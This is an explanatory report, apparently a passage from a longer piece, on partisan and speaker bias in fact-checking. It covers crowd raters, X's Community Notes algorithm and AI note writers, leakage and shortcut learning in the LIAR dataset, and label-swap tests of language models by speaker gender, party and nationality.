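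Draws and colleagues say that they can draw no conclusion from this about whether raters favoured their own side. There are several reasons why they could have missed a partisan gap like the ones in other experiments:

- Each person judged only six American politicians' statements, about three from each party. The other three political statements were Australian, and American partisans have little reason to take sides between Australia's Labor and Liberal parties.
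- The test looked for any pattern across four groups of raters and four parties, which makes it less sensitive to a simple preference among Democrats and Republicans for their own side.
- Raters may not have known which party a lesser-known politician belonged to.
- The researchers reduced all answers to false, neutral or true, so a small shift in belief often wouldn't show.

Raters did overestimate the truth of statements by people they liked and underestimate it for people they disliked. The correlation was 0.25, so liking accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in error. This doesn't prove that liking caused the error, because nobody randomly varied the speakers' names, and a plausible statement might make a rater like the politician more. Still, it suggests that feelings about individual speakers affected raters, even though the test of party loyalty found no effect. Draws and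 colleagues recommend hiding the speaker's identity where possible.

They also found that raters were on average 0.33 too generous on a scale where false is −1 and true is 1. Averaging can't fix this kind of error. The excess was almost the same (0.32) in an earlier set of ratings, which the researchers had used to form their hypotheses. In that earlier data, people seemed to overrate their own party's statements most, so they were more accurate about other parties. The last row of the table above shows how this can happen. Opponents' distrust counteracts their general over-belief and leaves them 5 points too low, while supporters are 25 points too high.

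### Learning what the other side thinks

Partisan favouritism was easy to find in two Argentine experiments reported in *Interactive Crowdsourcing to Fact-Check Politicians* (Espina Mairal, Bustos and colleagues, 2023). The experiments had 180 and 240 participants, all of whom liked one of the country's two main political leaders and disliked the other. Participants judged 20 statements as true or false. Half came from each side, and half of each side's statements were true according to Chequeado, an Argentine fact-checking organisation. Participants saw the politician's name, a short description of their office and the approximate date. They had no search engine, and in the first experiment each statement stayed on screen for only ten seconds.

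At the start, participants judged about 12 of the 20 statements correctly. They called about three more statements true from their own side's ten than from the other side's ten. In the second experiment, people whose feelings about the two sides' politicians differed more showed more bias (r = 0.61). Everyone saw the names, so these figures measure the partisan gap, not the cue effect.

In the first experiment, some people were paired with a supporter of the other party and others with a supporter of their own. Partners saw each other's answers and had a minute to discuss each disagreement, then everyone judged the statements again alone. A control group spent the time on unrelated questions. People paired with an opponent improved more than the control group, and their bias fell by about half. Those paired with someone from their own side did not improve significantly.

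Opposing pairs had more disagreements to discuss, so the researchers removed the conversation in the second experiment. They told participants how "the majority" had answered each statement, without saying which party the majority supported. Again, only answers from the other party's supporters improved accuracy more than judging the statements a second time without feedback. Participants who saw their own side's answers became more biased.

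People changed about the same number of answers after either kind of feedback, but after feedback from the other side they more often changed answers that favoured their own party. They got better at telling true statements from false ones without becoming more or less trusting overall. Neither experiment tested feedback from a politically mixed group, so it isn't clear whether that would work as well.

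The researchers then combined the revised answers by majority vote. Crowds of people who had received feedback from the other side got about 15 of the 20 statements right in the first experiment and 17 in the second. If each party votes as a bloc in a crowd split about evenly between them, the votes nearly cancel and a few extra members of one party can decide the result. When people vote less by party, what they know about the claim has more influence on the majority. Both experiments used the same 20 statements and recruited through university mailing lists, so these scores may not carry over to other claims or people.

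### Community Notes

X, formerly Twitter, relies on volunteers who choose what to check. Under its Community Notes programme, originally called Birdwatch, a user can propose a note explaining why a post may be misleading. Other users vote on whether the note is helpful.

Volunteers do not choose posts neutrally. In *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other* (2022), Allen, Martel and Rand found that Birdwatch users were more likely to flag posts by people from the other political side, and to think well of fact-checks by people on their own side. The flags could still be right. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers gave 57 of the flagged posts to professional fact-checkers, and in 86 per cent of cases at least one professional agreed that the post was misleading. Partisans may be good at finding opponents' errors because they are motivated to look for them. But requiring only one professional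 to agree is a lenient test, and the figure leaves out misleading posts that volunteers ignored.

To stop one side from outvoting the other, X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The algorithm, which *Birdwatch* (2022) describes, works out each rater's position from past votes, without asking about party. In simplified form, it predicts votes like this:

predicted vote = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

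The last term accounts for votes that follow the usual political division. Publication depends on the note's helpfulness, which is the support that remains after allowing for that division. For example, two notes might each have votes from eight people on the left and two on the right.

| Note | "Helpful" votes on the left | "Helpful" votes on the right | All votes | Midpoint of the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
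| A | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | 50% |
| B | 6 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 80% | 87.5% |

A simple count scores these notes equally. If all the raters are equally lenient and the two sides' positions are equally far from the centre, the algorithm's estimate is close to the midpoint, so it ranks note B higher. The real system is more cautious when there are few votes. The algorithm largely corrects for an unbalanced crowd, but not for an error that both sides share. If left and right both distrust a notorious account, they may agree on a note that is wrong.

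The method also depends on how people disagree. *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries* (2025) notes that X developed and tested it in the United States, where a single left–right scale describes political disagreement fairly well. Little research has examined how well the method suits countries with more complicated divisions.

Requiring agreement also keeps many notes from appearing. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains that the system holds back notes whose early votes are sharply polarised, even after dozens of ratings. Some of these notes are presumably partisan attacks, but others may be accurate corrections that one side rejects.

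### Whose posts get notes

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined 218,382 English-language notes written between January 2023 and June 2024. They inferred each poster's party mainly from the accounts that person followed, and used a language model to settle doubtful cases.

| | Republicans' posts | Democrats' posts |
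|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed notes | 60% | 40% |
| Proposed notes that raters found helpful | 10.4% | 6.8% |
| Share of helpful notes | 70% | 30% |

Republicans' posts received 2.3 times as many helpful notes, because users proposed 1.5 times as many notes on them and each note was about 1.5 times as likely to be rated helpful. Republicans' share of the helpful notes ranged from 64 per cent on the economy to 82 per cent on health.

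Having more Republicans on X doesn't explain the gap, because Democrats wrote more posts than Republicans in a random sample of 474,394. Notes on Republicans' posts also succeeded more often, even after the researchers adjusted for the topic and the poster's number of followers. If Democratic volunteers had proposed too many unfair notes on Republicans' posts, raters from both sides should have rejected more of them.

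This is better evidence of a real difference between the parties than the rating gap at PolitiFact, because it doesn't depend on journalists' verdicts. But Renault and colleagues go too far in saying that political bias among raters can't explain it. Raters can see who wrote a post, so a reputation that both sides accept could affect their votes. The study also covers only posts that volunteers chose to check, which may not be typical of what each party's supporters write. Volunteers proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, but only 13 were found helpful. The other 998 could include unfair attacks as well as fair corrections that his supporters voted down or that too few people rated, and the totals don't separate these.

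### Meta's change and AI note writers

Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in 2022, and Mark Zuckerberg both justified replacing fact-checkers with users partly by arguing that fact-checkers were biased against Republicans. Renault and colleagues' results suggest that Meta's switch to notes in the United States won't end the imbalance. Experts also criticised the switch over concerns about the quality and speed of notes (LSE USAPP blog, 2025).

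Notes may be more persuasive, however. In an experiment reported in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, notes did more than simple expert flags to convince readers that a post was misleading when the post suited the readers' politics. The advantage was 2.4 percentage points among Biden supporters and 4.5 among Trump supporters. Notes had no significant advantage for posts that went against readers' politics. Unlike simple flags, notes give reasons, so the advantage may have come from the explanation and not from trust in ordinary users.

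Since September 2025, X has also let AI programs write notes. According to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), by that November eight AI accounts were writing 5 to 10 per cent of the notes the public saw each day. Unlike the chatbots that users ask for fact-checks, these programs can't publish a note until human raters agree on it. Among notes with enough votes to judge, people found AI notes helpful about as often as human ones, but quality varied considerably between programs.

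Human voting stopped some obvious mistakes. Raters rejected one AI writer's note that described Donald Trump as a "private citizen" during his second term as president. They also never approved another AI writer's note, which wrongly claimed that an MSNBC video of an October 2025 protest dated from 2017. But screenshots of that draft spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on them in a since-deleted post.

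AI writers can propose notes much faster than volunteers can rate them. CJR found that well over three-quarters of the notes people and programs had written since September had not yet been rated. The programs' developers also help determine whose posts get checked, and X can't see how they build the programs. If the programs choose an unbalanced set of posts, volunteers can't correct that by voting down bad notes.

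## What did early automated fact-checkers learn from speaker details?

Computer scientists began training programs to rate political claims years before AI programs were writing notes for X. They had little data at first, because the earliest public collections of fact-checked claims held only a few hundred statements. *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) introduced LIAR, a far larger collection of 12,836 short statements that PolitiFact had rated, mostly between 2007 and 2016.

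Wang used PolitiFact's six ratings as the labels for programs to predict. He also included PolitiFact's verdicts on whether politicians had changed their positions, counting a complete reversal as False, a partial one as Half True and no change as True. Republicans made 5,687 of the statements and Democrats 4,150. Most of the others came from sources without a party, such as Facebook posts.

Each statement comes with speaker metadata. This is the entry for a claim that states with right-to-work laws don't have budget deficits:

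| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subject | Economy, labour, states, unions, workers |
| Speaker | Nicholas Kettle |
| Job | State senator |
| State | Rhode Island |
| Party | Republican |
| Setting | A radio talk show |
| Past ratings | Barely True 1, all others 0 |
| Label | Barely True |

The past ratings cover five of the six categories. LIAR has no count of how often PolitiFact rated a speaker True.

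### Combining words with speaker details

Wang wanted to know how well a program could label a claim from its words alone, and whether speaker details would help. He built a neural network, a program containing many adjustable numbers, which training changes little by little so that its predictions fit the examples better. His hybrid network worked in four steps:

1. It turned each word into a list of numbers, ran small pattern detectors along the sentence and kept each detector's strongest response.
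2. It gave each speaker detail, such as "Republican", its own list of numbers. These started out random and changed during training.
3. Further layers condensed the speaker details, and the network joined the result to its summary of the words.
4. A final layer turned the combined list into six probabilities, one for each rating. The rating with the highest probability was the verdict.

The network had no evidence to check claims against. For example, LIAR includes Donald Trump's claim, from the speech announcing his candidacy, that economic growth is never below zero. PolitiFact rated it Pants on Fire because growth had been below zero 42 times in 68 years. The network received Trump's words, his name and the setting, but not the growth figures, so it could only predict the rating from patterns in other rated claims.

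Wang trained the network on 10,269 statements, chose its settings using a validation set of 1,284 and tested it on the remaining 1,283. A program that always guessed the most common label would have labelled 20.8 per cent of the test statements correctly.

| Information used | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Test change from words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 26.0% | 27.0% | – |
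| Words and subject | 26.3% | 23.5% | −3.5 |
| Words and speaker's name | 27.7% | 24.8% | −2.2 |
| Words and job | 27.0% | 25.8% | −1.2 |
| Words and state | 24.6% | 25.6% | −1.4 |
| Words and party | 25.9% | 24.8% | −2.2 |
| Words and setting | 25.1% | 24.3% | −2.7 |
| Words and past ratings | 24.6% | 24.1% | −2.9 |
| Words and all fields | 24.7% | 27.4% | +0.4 |

Every field lowered test accuracy when Wang added it on its own, although the speaker's name, job and subject raised validation accuracy. Adding all the fields together raised test accuracy by 0.4 points, or about five statements, and lowered validation accuracy by 1.3 points.

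Wang concluded that combining speaker details with text brings significant improvements, but these results don't support that. With 1,283 test statements, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a gain of 0.4 points could easily be chance, as could some of the losses. Wang also trained the hybrid network for half as many passes through the data as the text-only network, so the added fields weren't the only difference between them.

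### Gains from speaker profiles

Later the same year, Long, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Fake News Detection Through Multi-Perspective Speaker Profiles*, reported a much larger improvement on the same data. They used an LSTM, a type of network that reads words in order and keeps a running memory of them. They added attention, which gives some words more weight than others, and made the weights depend on the speaker's profile and the topic, so the same word could count for more from one politician than from another. They also fed the profile into the network as a separate input.

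| Details added to the words | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 25.5% |
| Party | 25.7% |
| Job | 25.7% |
| Location of the speech | 26.8% |
| Party, job and location | 27.9% |
| Past ratings | 38.5% |
| All four | 41.5% |

Long and colleagues emphasise that their best result is 14.5 points above the earlier record, but they measured from 27.0 per cent, Wang's score for words alone, rather than from his best score of 27.4. Nearly all of the improvement came from past ratings. Without them, the network scored only half a point more than Wang's best. Party on its own added 0.2 points, or two or three more statements classified correctly out of 1,283.

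Kirilin and Strube (2018), in *Exploiting a speaker's credibility to detect fake news*, replaced LIAR's past ratings with a larger record drawn from PolitiFact. According to *A Survey on Natural Language Processing for Fake News Detection* (2018), their LSTM scored 41.5 per cent with LIAR's own details and 45.7 per cent with the larger record. *Sentimental LIAR* (2020) gives the same top score and compares it with Wang's 27.4 per cent. The survey also reports that the network's attention scores were higher for the speaker's record than for the claim. Attention scores are only a rough guide to what determines a verdict, but these suggest that the verdicts depended on the speaker's record at least as much as on the claim.

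A speaker's name can give a classifier some of the same information as the speaker's past ratings. In *Discovering Differential Features* (2019), removing the name from a LIAR classifier reduced its accuracy more than removing the job, state, party or past ratings did. From the name, a network can learn how PolitiFact tends to rate that person's other statements, and it can often do without the party label because the name already implies it.

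### Past ratings that contain the answer

The past ratings in LIAR include the rating that the classifier is supposed to predict. Alhindi, Petridis and Muresan (2018) describe the five columns of past ratings as a total "including the current statement" in the documentation for LIAR-PLUS, their extended version of the dataset. Wang had also warned users to subtract the current label before using the counts.

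Kettle's record contains a single rating, Barely True, which is the rating of the statement being classified. A classifier can get the right answer by copying the record and ignoring what he said. The entry for *The Walking Dead*, a television series, also has one rating, Pants on Fire, which is again the correct label. Even an empty record can reveal the answer. North Korea's entry has a zero in every column because PolitiFact rated its statement True, the one rating that LIAR doesn't count.

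After subtraction, all three records contain only zeros and no longer distinguish the statements. Subtraction matters much less for Mitt Romney, who has 176 counted ratings. But LIAR's 3,341 speakers average fewer than four statements each, and since a few politicians have hundreds, most must have very few.

Long and colleagues don't mention subtracting the current rating from a speaker's record. This kind of leakage might explain why they reached 38.5 per cent accuracy with past ratings, while Wang reached only 24.1. Trump's most common counted rating is False, with 114 out of 326, so a program that always guessed False for him would be right at most 35 per cent of the time. For Romney, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton, the limit is 33 or 34 per cent. Little-known speakers should be harder to predict because they have hardly any record. An average of 38.5 per cent across all speakers therefore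 looks too high, although the network also used the statements' words. Only rerunning it with the current ratings subtracted could show whether leakage raised the score.

Kirilin and Strube's dataset, *Speaker2Credit* (2018), gives one set of totals for each speaker and adds the missing count of True ratings. Users also need to subtract the current statement's rating from these totals. Otherwise, if a speaker has only one statement, the totals reveal its rating, whatever it is.

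Subtraction doesn't remove ratings that PolitiFact published later. LIAR attaches the same 473 ratings to a claim Obama made in a Democratic primary debate as to claims he made in office, and lists his job as "President" in both cases. A classifier trained on these entries rates a candidate's claims partly from verdicts that fact-checkers reached years later, which wouldn't have been available at the time of the debate. *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) still uses the counts to set starting beliefs about speakers in a simulation of how people judge claims.

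### Learning a party's reputation

A classifier could still learn the wrong thing from accurate, properly dated records, because training rewards it for matching the labels, however it does so. In shortcut learning, a model relies on a pattern that predicts the labels in its training data but isn't what the task is meant to measure. If an archive contains more false ratings for one party, the speaker's party helps to predict ratings, and the classifier will apply that pattern to new claims by the party's members, whether the pattern comes from real differences in accuracy, the choice of claims or unfair verdicts. People dispute which of these explains PolitiFact's ratings.

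Suppose an archive has 100 claims from each of two parties. Sixty of party A's claims are false, compared with 40 of party B's. A classifier uses only a claim's wording to judge whether it looks true, looks false or is unclear. For both true and false claims, it judges 50 per cent correctly, 20 per cent wrongly and 30 per cent as unclear. It guesses at random when a claim is unclear.

Once an automated fact-checker is given the speaker's party, it makes the fewest errors by labelling unclear claims false if they come from party A and true if they come from party B. When a claim's wording clearly favours one label, the fact-checker still uses that label.

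| | Words only | Words and party |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, out of 200 | 130 | 136 |
| A's true claims called false, out of 40 | 14 | 20 |
| B's true claims called false, out of 60 | 21 | 12 |
| A's false claims called true, out of 60 | 21 | 12 |
| B's false claims called true, out of 40 | 14 | 20 |

Accuracy rises from 65 to 68 per cent, so a researcher who looked only at the total would prefer the second classifier. But it rejects half of party A's true claims, up from 35 per cent, and accepts half of party B's false ones. It has become stricter with A and more lenient with B, without getting any better at reading the claims themselves.

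Suppose also that the parties are equally accurate, and that the gap in the archive came from how checkers chose claims. On 100 new claims from each party, half of them true, both classifiers are right 65 per cent of the time, so the second has lost its advantage. But it still rejects 25 of A's 50 true claims and only 10 of B's.

Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, make a similar argument about individual speakers. If PolitiFact checks a politician's controversial falsehoods but not the true, uncontroversial remarks, a classifier trained on that record can misjudge the politician's ordinary claims, even though the speaker appears in its training data. A newly created account has no record to use. For these reasons, they left speaker metadata out of their experiments.

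The early results don't show how strongly classifiers relied on party. Wang and Long and colleagues measured how many verdicts their networks got right but did not run a label swap. Adding party barely changed accuracy, but it may still have changed many verdicts, correcting some and spoiling about as many others. On the new claims in the example, adding party leaves accuracy unchanged but alters about 15 per cent of the verdicts.

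### From reputation to evidence

Deleting the speaker fields doesn't remove every shortcut. In Woon's sample, PolitiFact tended to give better ratings to statements that sounded Democratic, and a classifier could learn that association from the wording. *Dual-Debias* (2026) finds that topics and keywords in fact-checking datasets are often associated with particular verdicts, which makes classifiers look more accurate than they are. It tests classifiers on balanced English and Chinese datasets designed to break those associations, and introduces the Chinese one. Balancing true and false claims within each party would also break the association between party labels and verdicts. In the example above, this removes the second classifier's advantage.

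In *Where is your Evidence* (2018), Alhindi and colleagues gave programs evidence to check claims against. They added a passage from PolitiFact's own article to each LIAR statement, usually the closing summary without the sentence containing the verdict. They measured performance with the F1 score, which penalises both wrong labels and missed cases. On the six ratings, their simplest classifier scored 0.25 with the statement alone and 0.37 with the passage added. Adding the speaker's past ratings and measures of the claim's tone instead of the passage left the score at 0.25.

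However, journalists write these passages after weighing the evidence, so a checker wouldn't have them before reaching a verdict, and their wording often reveals the result. In one passage, PolitiFact says a Florida Democratic Party advertisement "exaggerates", which Alhindi and colleagues say points to the correct label, Half True. They later had to expand their list of words to remove because it had missed some. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) reports the same problem in a newer set of 3,000 PolitiFact claims, where the supposed evidence sometimes includes the label itself.

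FEVER, a dataset of 185,445 claims drawn from Wikipedia, avoided PolitiFact's summaries by using Wikipedia sentences as evidence. Programs had to classify whether these sentences supported or refuted a claim. The 2018 survey links this approach to the worry of Andreas Vlachos, one of FEVER's creators, that judging claims by who made them could silence minorities. But FEVER's claims and evidence may differ considerably in style from those in a political campaign.

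Large language models then replaced most of these specially trained classifiers. Pelrine and colleagues asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to score LIAR statements for truthfulness from 0 to 100, without speaker details or training on the dataset. When they counted statements labelled Half True or above as true and chose the best cut-off score, GPT-4 was right 68.2 per cent of the time. The best previous result from the statements' words alone was 62 per cent.

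Some of PolitiFact's verdicts might have been in GPT-4's training data, so the researchers also collected LIAR-New, a set of 1,957 more recent claims. Three annotators marked whether each claim contained enough context to judge. GPT-4 did worse as the context became poorer, as a program using knowledge of the world should. RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model that the researchers had trained on LIAR's labels, instead did better, and did best on claims that the annotators considered impossible to judge. This suggests that it was relying on patterns in the data rather than facts. It also did badly on a different collection of fact-checked articles in English, where it was right 47.5 per cent of the time, compared with 67.8 per cent for GPT-4.

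The annotators put 449 of the 1,957 claims in the impossible category. Some contained no claim at all, while others lacked a detail that general knowledge couldn't supply. GPT-4 refused to score one LIAR statement in which an unnamed speaker boasts of saying no to "these big bank bailouts". Without the speaker's name, nobody can tell whose record to look up. Early classifiers used the speaker's name both to settle what a claim meant and to guess whether it was true, and the two uses can't be separated in their accuracy scores. Researchers now use LIAR to test language models in ways that can separate them. For example, *Unequal Verdicts* (Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2026) kept the statements fixed and changed only the gender in the speaker's job title.

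## Do language models change their verdict when only the speaker changes?

Researchers have tested language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with label swaps, which change only the description of the speaker.

One claim in the LIAR dataset is that illegal immigration costs state taxpayers over $3 billion a year. The version used by Chalehchaleh and colleagues labels it false. They gave the claim to GPT-4.1 Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, with three versions of the speaker's job title, running each version five times and taking the most common answer.

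| Speaker | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Assembly member | False |
| Assemblyman | True |
| Assemblywoman | False |

### How a label swap works

A careful label swap has five steps:

1. Researchers collect claims whose truth they know. They drop any that reveal the speaker or would mean something different if someone else said them.
2. They write several versions of each prompt, changing only the speaker label.
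3. They give the model each version in a separate conversation, so that earlier answers can't affect later ones.
4. They compare the verdicts on each claim across the labels.
5. They repeat some prompts with nothing changed, to find out how often the verdict changes by chance.

For *N* claims and two labels, X and Y, let *a* be the number that the model calls true under X but false under Y, and *b* the number it calls false under X but true under Y.

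flip rate = (*a* + *b*) / *N*

directional effect = (*a* − *b*) / *N*

The table compares two invented models that judge 1,000 claims, first with a man as the speaker (X) and then with a woman (Y). A positive directional effect means the model is stricter with Y.

| | True for the man, false for the woman | False for the man, true for the woman | Flip rate | Directional effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
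| Erratic model | 100 | 100 | 20% | 0 |
| Biased model | 30 | 0 | 3% | 3 points |

The erratic model changes a fifth of its verdicts but favours neither men nor women, while the biased model changes far fewer, always to women's disadvantage. But a directional effect of zero doesn't prove that a model is fair. It could be stricter with women on defence and with men on childcare, and the two biases could cancel out.

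### Gendered job titles

Chalehchaleh and colleagues tested six models, all older and smaller than today's leading ones, on 8,243 LIAR statements (4,805 true and 3,438 false). They paired each statement with neutral, male and female versions of the speaker's job title, and left out cases where the title or statement revealed the speaker's identity or gender.

Changing the speaker's title from male to female flipped 6.5 per cent of verdicts from GPT-4.1 Mini and 23.6 per cent from Llama-3.2 3B, the smallest of the open models. The net shifts in either direction were much smaller.

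| Model | Extra "false" verdicts for men, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 2.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Qwen-3 14B | −0.7 |
| Phi-4 14B | −0.8 |

For Llama-3.2 3B, these figures imply that 12.9 per cent of verdicts went from false to true when the speaker was changed from a man to a woman, while 10.7 per cent went from true to false, so most of the flips cancelled out. Three models were slightly stricter with men and two with women, so the results don't suggest a bias shared by all language models.

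Some flips may be reasonable, because changing the speaker can change what a statement means. One published example, "For the past year, I was censored and muzzled", is a different claim when a different person says it. In another, a "Former Female President" says that everything she said on the campaign trail was accurate. The United States has never had a female president, so a model might reject the claim because no such person exists.

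GPT-4.1 Mini also treated the neutral titles differently. Its verdict under the neutral title differed from its verdicts under both gendered titles on 7.4 per cent of claims. The male title produced the differing verdict on 3.0 per cent of claims, and the female title on 3.5 per cent. The researchers suggest that safety training makes the model more consistent when a prompt mentions gender. A simpler explanation is that "male judge" and "female judge" are slightly odd phrases, while "judge" is not. Testing titles with an irrelevant word added, such as "tall judge", would help to distinguish between these explanations.

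### How much of the flipping is random?

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. Chalehchaleh and colleagues ran each model five times on its default settings but don't report how often verdicts changed when the prompt stayed the same. Without that number, readers can't tell how much of the flip rate comes from the speaker's gender.

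Random variation could account for a lot of it. If a model answers "true" to a claim with probability *p*, two runs of the same prompt will disagree with this probability:

2 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

A model that gives its usual answer 90 per cent of the time will therefore give different answers on 18 per cent of pairs. A model that gave its usual answer about 86 per cent of the time on every claim would match Llama-3.2 3B's flip rate even if gender had no effect on its answers.

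If all the flips were random, every pair of labels would also have about the same flip rate. Llama-3.2 3B and Phi-4 fit this closely, with rates of 23.1 to 23.6 per cent and 14.2 to 14.6 per cent across the three pairs. GPT-4.1 Mini doesn't fit, because its figures imply a rate of 6.5 per cent between the male and female titles, but 10.4 and 10.9 per cent between the neutral title and each of these. The similar rates for Llama and Phi-4 don't prove that those models ignored the titles, because a model that reacts erratically to any change of wording could also produce them.

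Chance is unlikely to explain the larger directional effects. Random flips go both ways about equally often, so with 8,243 claims and a flip rate of 23.6 per cent, they would typically leave a net difference of about half a percentage point in a single run. Llama-3.2 3B's difference is much larger, at 2.2 points. The model therefore seems to be slightly biased against men, as well as very unstable.

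Some newer models are steadier. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) reports that three of Anthropic's Claude models, given the same true-or-false prompts twice, repeated 96 to 97 per cent of their verdicts. Even these models changed 3 to 4 per cent of their verdicts when the speaker stayed the same. If GPT-4.1 Mini varies as much, chance would produce about half of its male–female flip rate. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) also found that its chatbots gave highly consistent verdicts when different people asked about the same headline.

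### Party labels and the meaning of a statement

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, tested the effect of party labels by asking models where 200 statements from Austrian election manifestos of 1986 to 2013 stood on immigration. For example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" could become "We Greens stand for…" or name one of three other parties instead.

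Four models, all now old (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1), coded every statement as positive, neutral or negative towards immigration. Each model saw each statement with each of the four party labels and with no label. The researchers ran everything ten times on the least random setting and took the most common answer, so random variation should matter less here than in the study of job titles.

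| Label | Change in "positive" codings | Change in "negative" codings |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | +13.9 points | −10.9 points |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | +6.7 points | −5.6 points |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −15.9 points | +17.2 points |

The centre-right People's Party label made codings slightly more negative, but the effect was statistically significant only in the analyses that accounted for differences between statements.

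Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated, with language models, a 2018 experiment in which Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer gave the same statements to ten human coders, with party labels assigned at random. The human coders also judged statements more positively under the Green label and more negatively under the Freedom Party label. The two centrist labels had no detectable effect.

The Green label raised positive codings by 22 points among people. Vallejo Vera and Driggers estimate the effect on models at 45.6 points using the same statistical method, and conclude that party labels influence models more than people. That estimate is for a typical statement, where their coefficients imply that the label raises the chance of a positive coding from 14 to 60 per cent. Averaged over all statements, the implied rise is only from 42 to 56 per cent, which is the 13.9 points in the table. Presumably many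 statements are so clear that no label would change how a model codes them.

Models may differ from people partly because they are more consistent. When a label is enough to change how a borderline statement is coded, a consistent model will change its coding nearly every time, whereas ten people with different standards will not all change theirs. The evidence that only models react to centrist parties is fairly strong for the Social Democrats, but for the People's Party the human and model estimates are too imprecise to tell apart.

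The 17-point effect of the Freedom Party label is not an estimate of how much party would change a verdict of true or false, because the task was different. A "modern and objective" immigration policy could be more welcoming or stricter, and knowing that the Freedom Party wrote the sentence helps a reader decide which. A coder who uses the label may therefore be reading the statement correctly. By contrast, the unemployment rate in Ohio is the same whoever quotes it.

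### When the speaker doesn't fit the message

Germani and Spitale tested nationality in a much larger experiment, *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025). They had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok 2, a model from the French company Mistral, and the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner) write 4,800 statements on 24 political, social and health topics. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten descriptions of the author, for a total of 192,000 ratings. Some prompts named no author, while others attributed the statement to an AI model, "a person", or a person from China, France or the United States.

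When no author was given, average agreement was mostly above 90 per cent. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models, most of all in DeepSeek, where it fell by 6.2 points overall. The falls were generally larger on politics and international relations.

| Model | Change on politics and international relations when the author is from China |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 points |
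| Grok 2 | −14.2 points |
| Mistral | −4.5 points (not significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.6 points |

Germani and Spitale call this an anti-Chinese bias, but one of their examples suggests that DeepSeek may have marked a statement down because it didn't fit the views expected of a Chinese author. DeepSeek gave a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85 per cent agreement when the author was "a person" and 0 per cent when the author was "a person from China". Its reasoning was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese authors than with unsigned ones, which a general distrust of Chinese people wouldn't predict.

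Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, argues that such results may reflect how well the source fits the position. He reports an experiment, with a plan registered in advance, in which newer models rated the strength of political arguments from 0 to 1. These are the average ratings that GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, gave to two arguments about American AI policy:

| Argument | From CODEPINK, an anti-war group | From College Republicans |
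|---|---|---|
| For national security | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| For civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 |

The national security argument scored far lower when it came from an anti-war group, while the source hardly affected the civil rights argument. A fixed preference for Republicans would have raised their scores on both arguments. Some models showed similar but smaller patterns with German and Swiss sources, though GPT-4o showed little sign of them. Loi points out that the experiment didn't separate fit from familiarity or expertise, so fit is a plausible but unproven explanation.

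A surprising source can also make an argument more convincing. In an earlier, less controlled test by Loi, Claude Sonnet 4 raised its rating from 0.65 to 0.75 for an argument to loosen Germany's limit on public debt when told that it came from Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative. The model wrote that his change of position added to the argument's credibility. People make the same inference about politicians who speak against their own side, and it is often sound. But here the attribution was invented for the test, and Lindner had not changed his position.

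This complicates label swaps. If researchers take a Republican's attack on Democrats and label the speaker a Democrat, a model may react to the strange combination rather than to the party. It might rate the claim lower because the quotation seems fake, or higher because a speaker who criticises their own party seems honest. Either change could look like a bias for or against Democrats.

Reacting to a source isn't always a mistake, because relying on a credible one is often reasonable. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) gave models questions, each with someone's endorsement of a wrong answer. The models changed their answers far more often when the endorsement came from an apparently credible outside source than when it came from the user.

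### Changing the words instead

A claim's wording can affect its verdict even when no speaker is mentioned. In *PolBiX*, Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues (2025) replaced one word in each of 930 German claims with a euphemism or a harsher term, such as "mandatory contributions" for "social contributions". Two annotators had checked that the new word did not change the facts claimed. Six models then judged both versions true or false, three times each.

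Judgemental words, such as a German word meaning "dirt slingers" for coal power plants, made all six models more likely to answer "false". The political slant of the new word had a significant effect in only three models, and its direction varied. OpenAI's o4-mini favoured left-leaning wording on social issues but right-leaning wording on economic ones.

Jakob and colleagues also told the models to judge objectively, without political interpretation, but this did not remove the effect of judgemental words. Llama 3.3 70B went from favouring left-leaning wording overall to favouring right-leaning wording on economic claims. Llama 4 Maverick failed to give a valid answer to 92 per cent of the prompts.

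The annotators often disagreed about a word's political slant, which makes a real effect of slant harder to detect. The effect of judgemental words is clearer, but it may not be an error. A model that answers "false" to a claim about "dirt slingers" may be rejecting only the insult.

These results don't show whether wording matters more than the speaker, because the studies of speakers used different claims, models and languages. To compare the two effects, researchers would have to vary both the wording and the speaker in the same claims. The results do show why speaker labels need to be equally neutral when one is swapped for another. "Democratic senator" and "far-right senator", for instance, differ in tone as well as party.

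### Party labels and true-or-false verdicts

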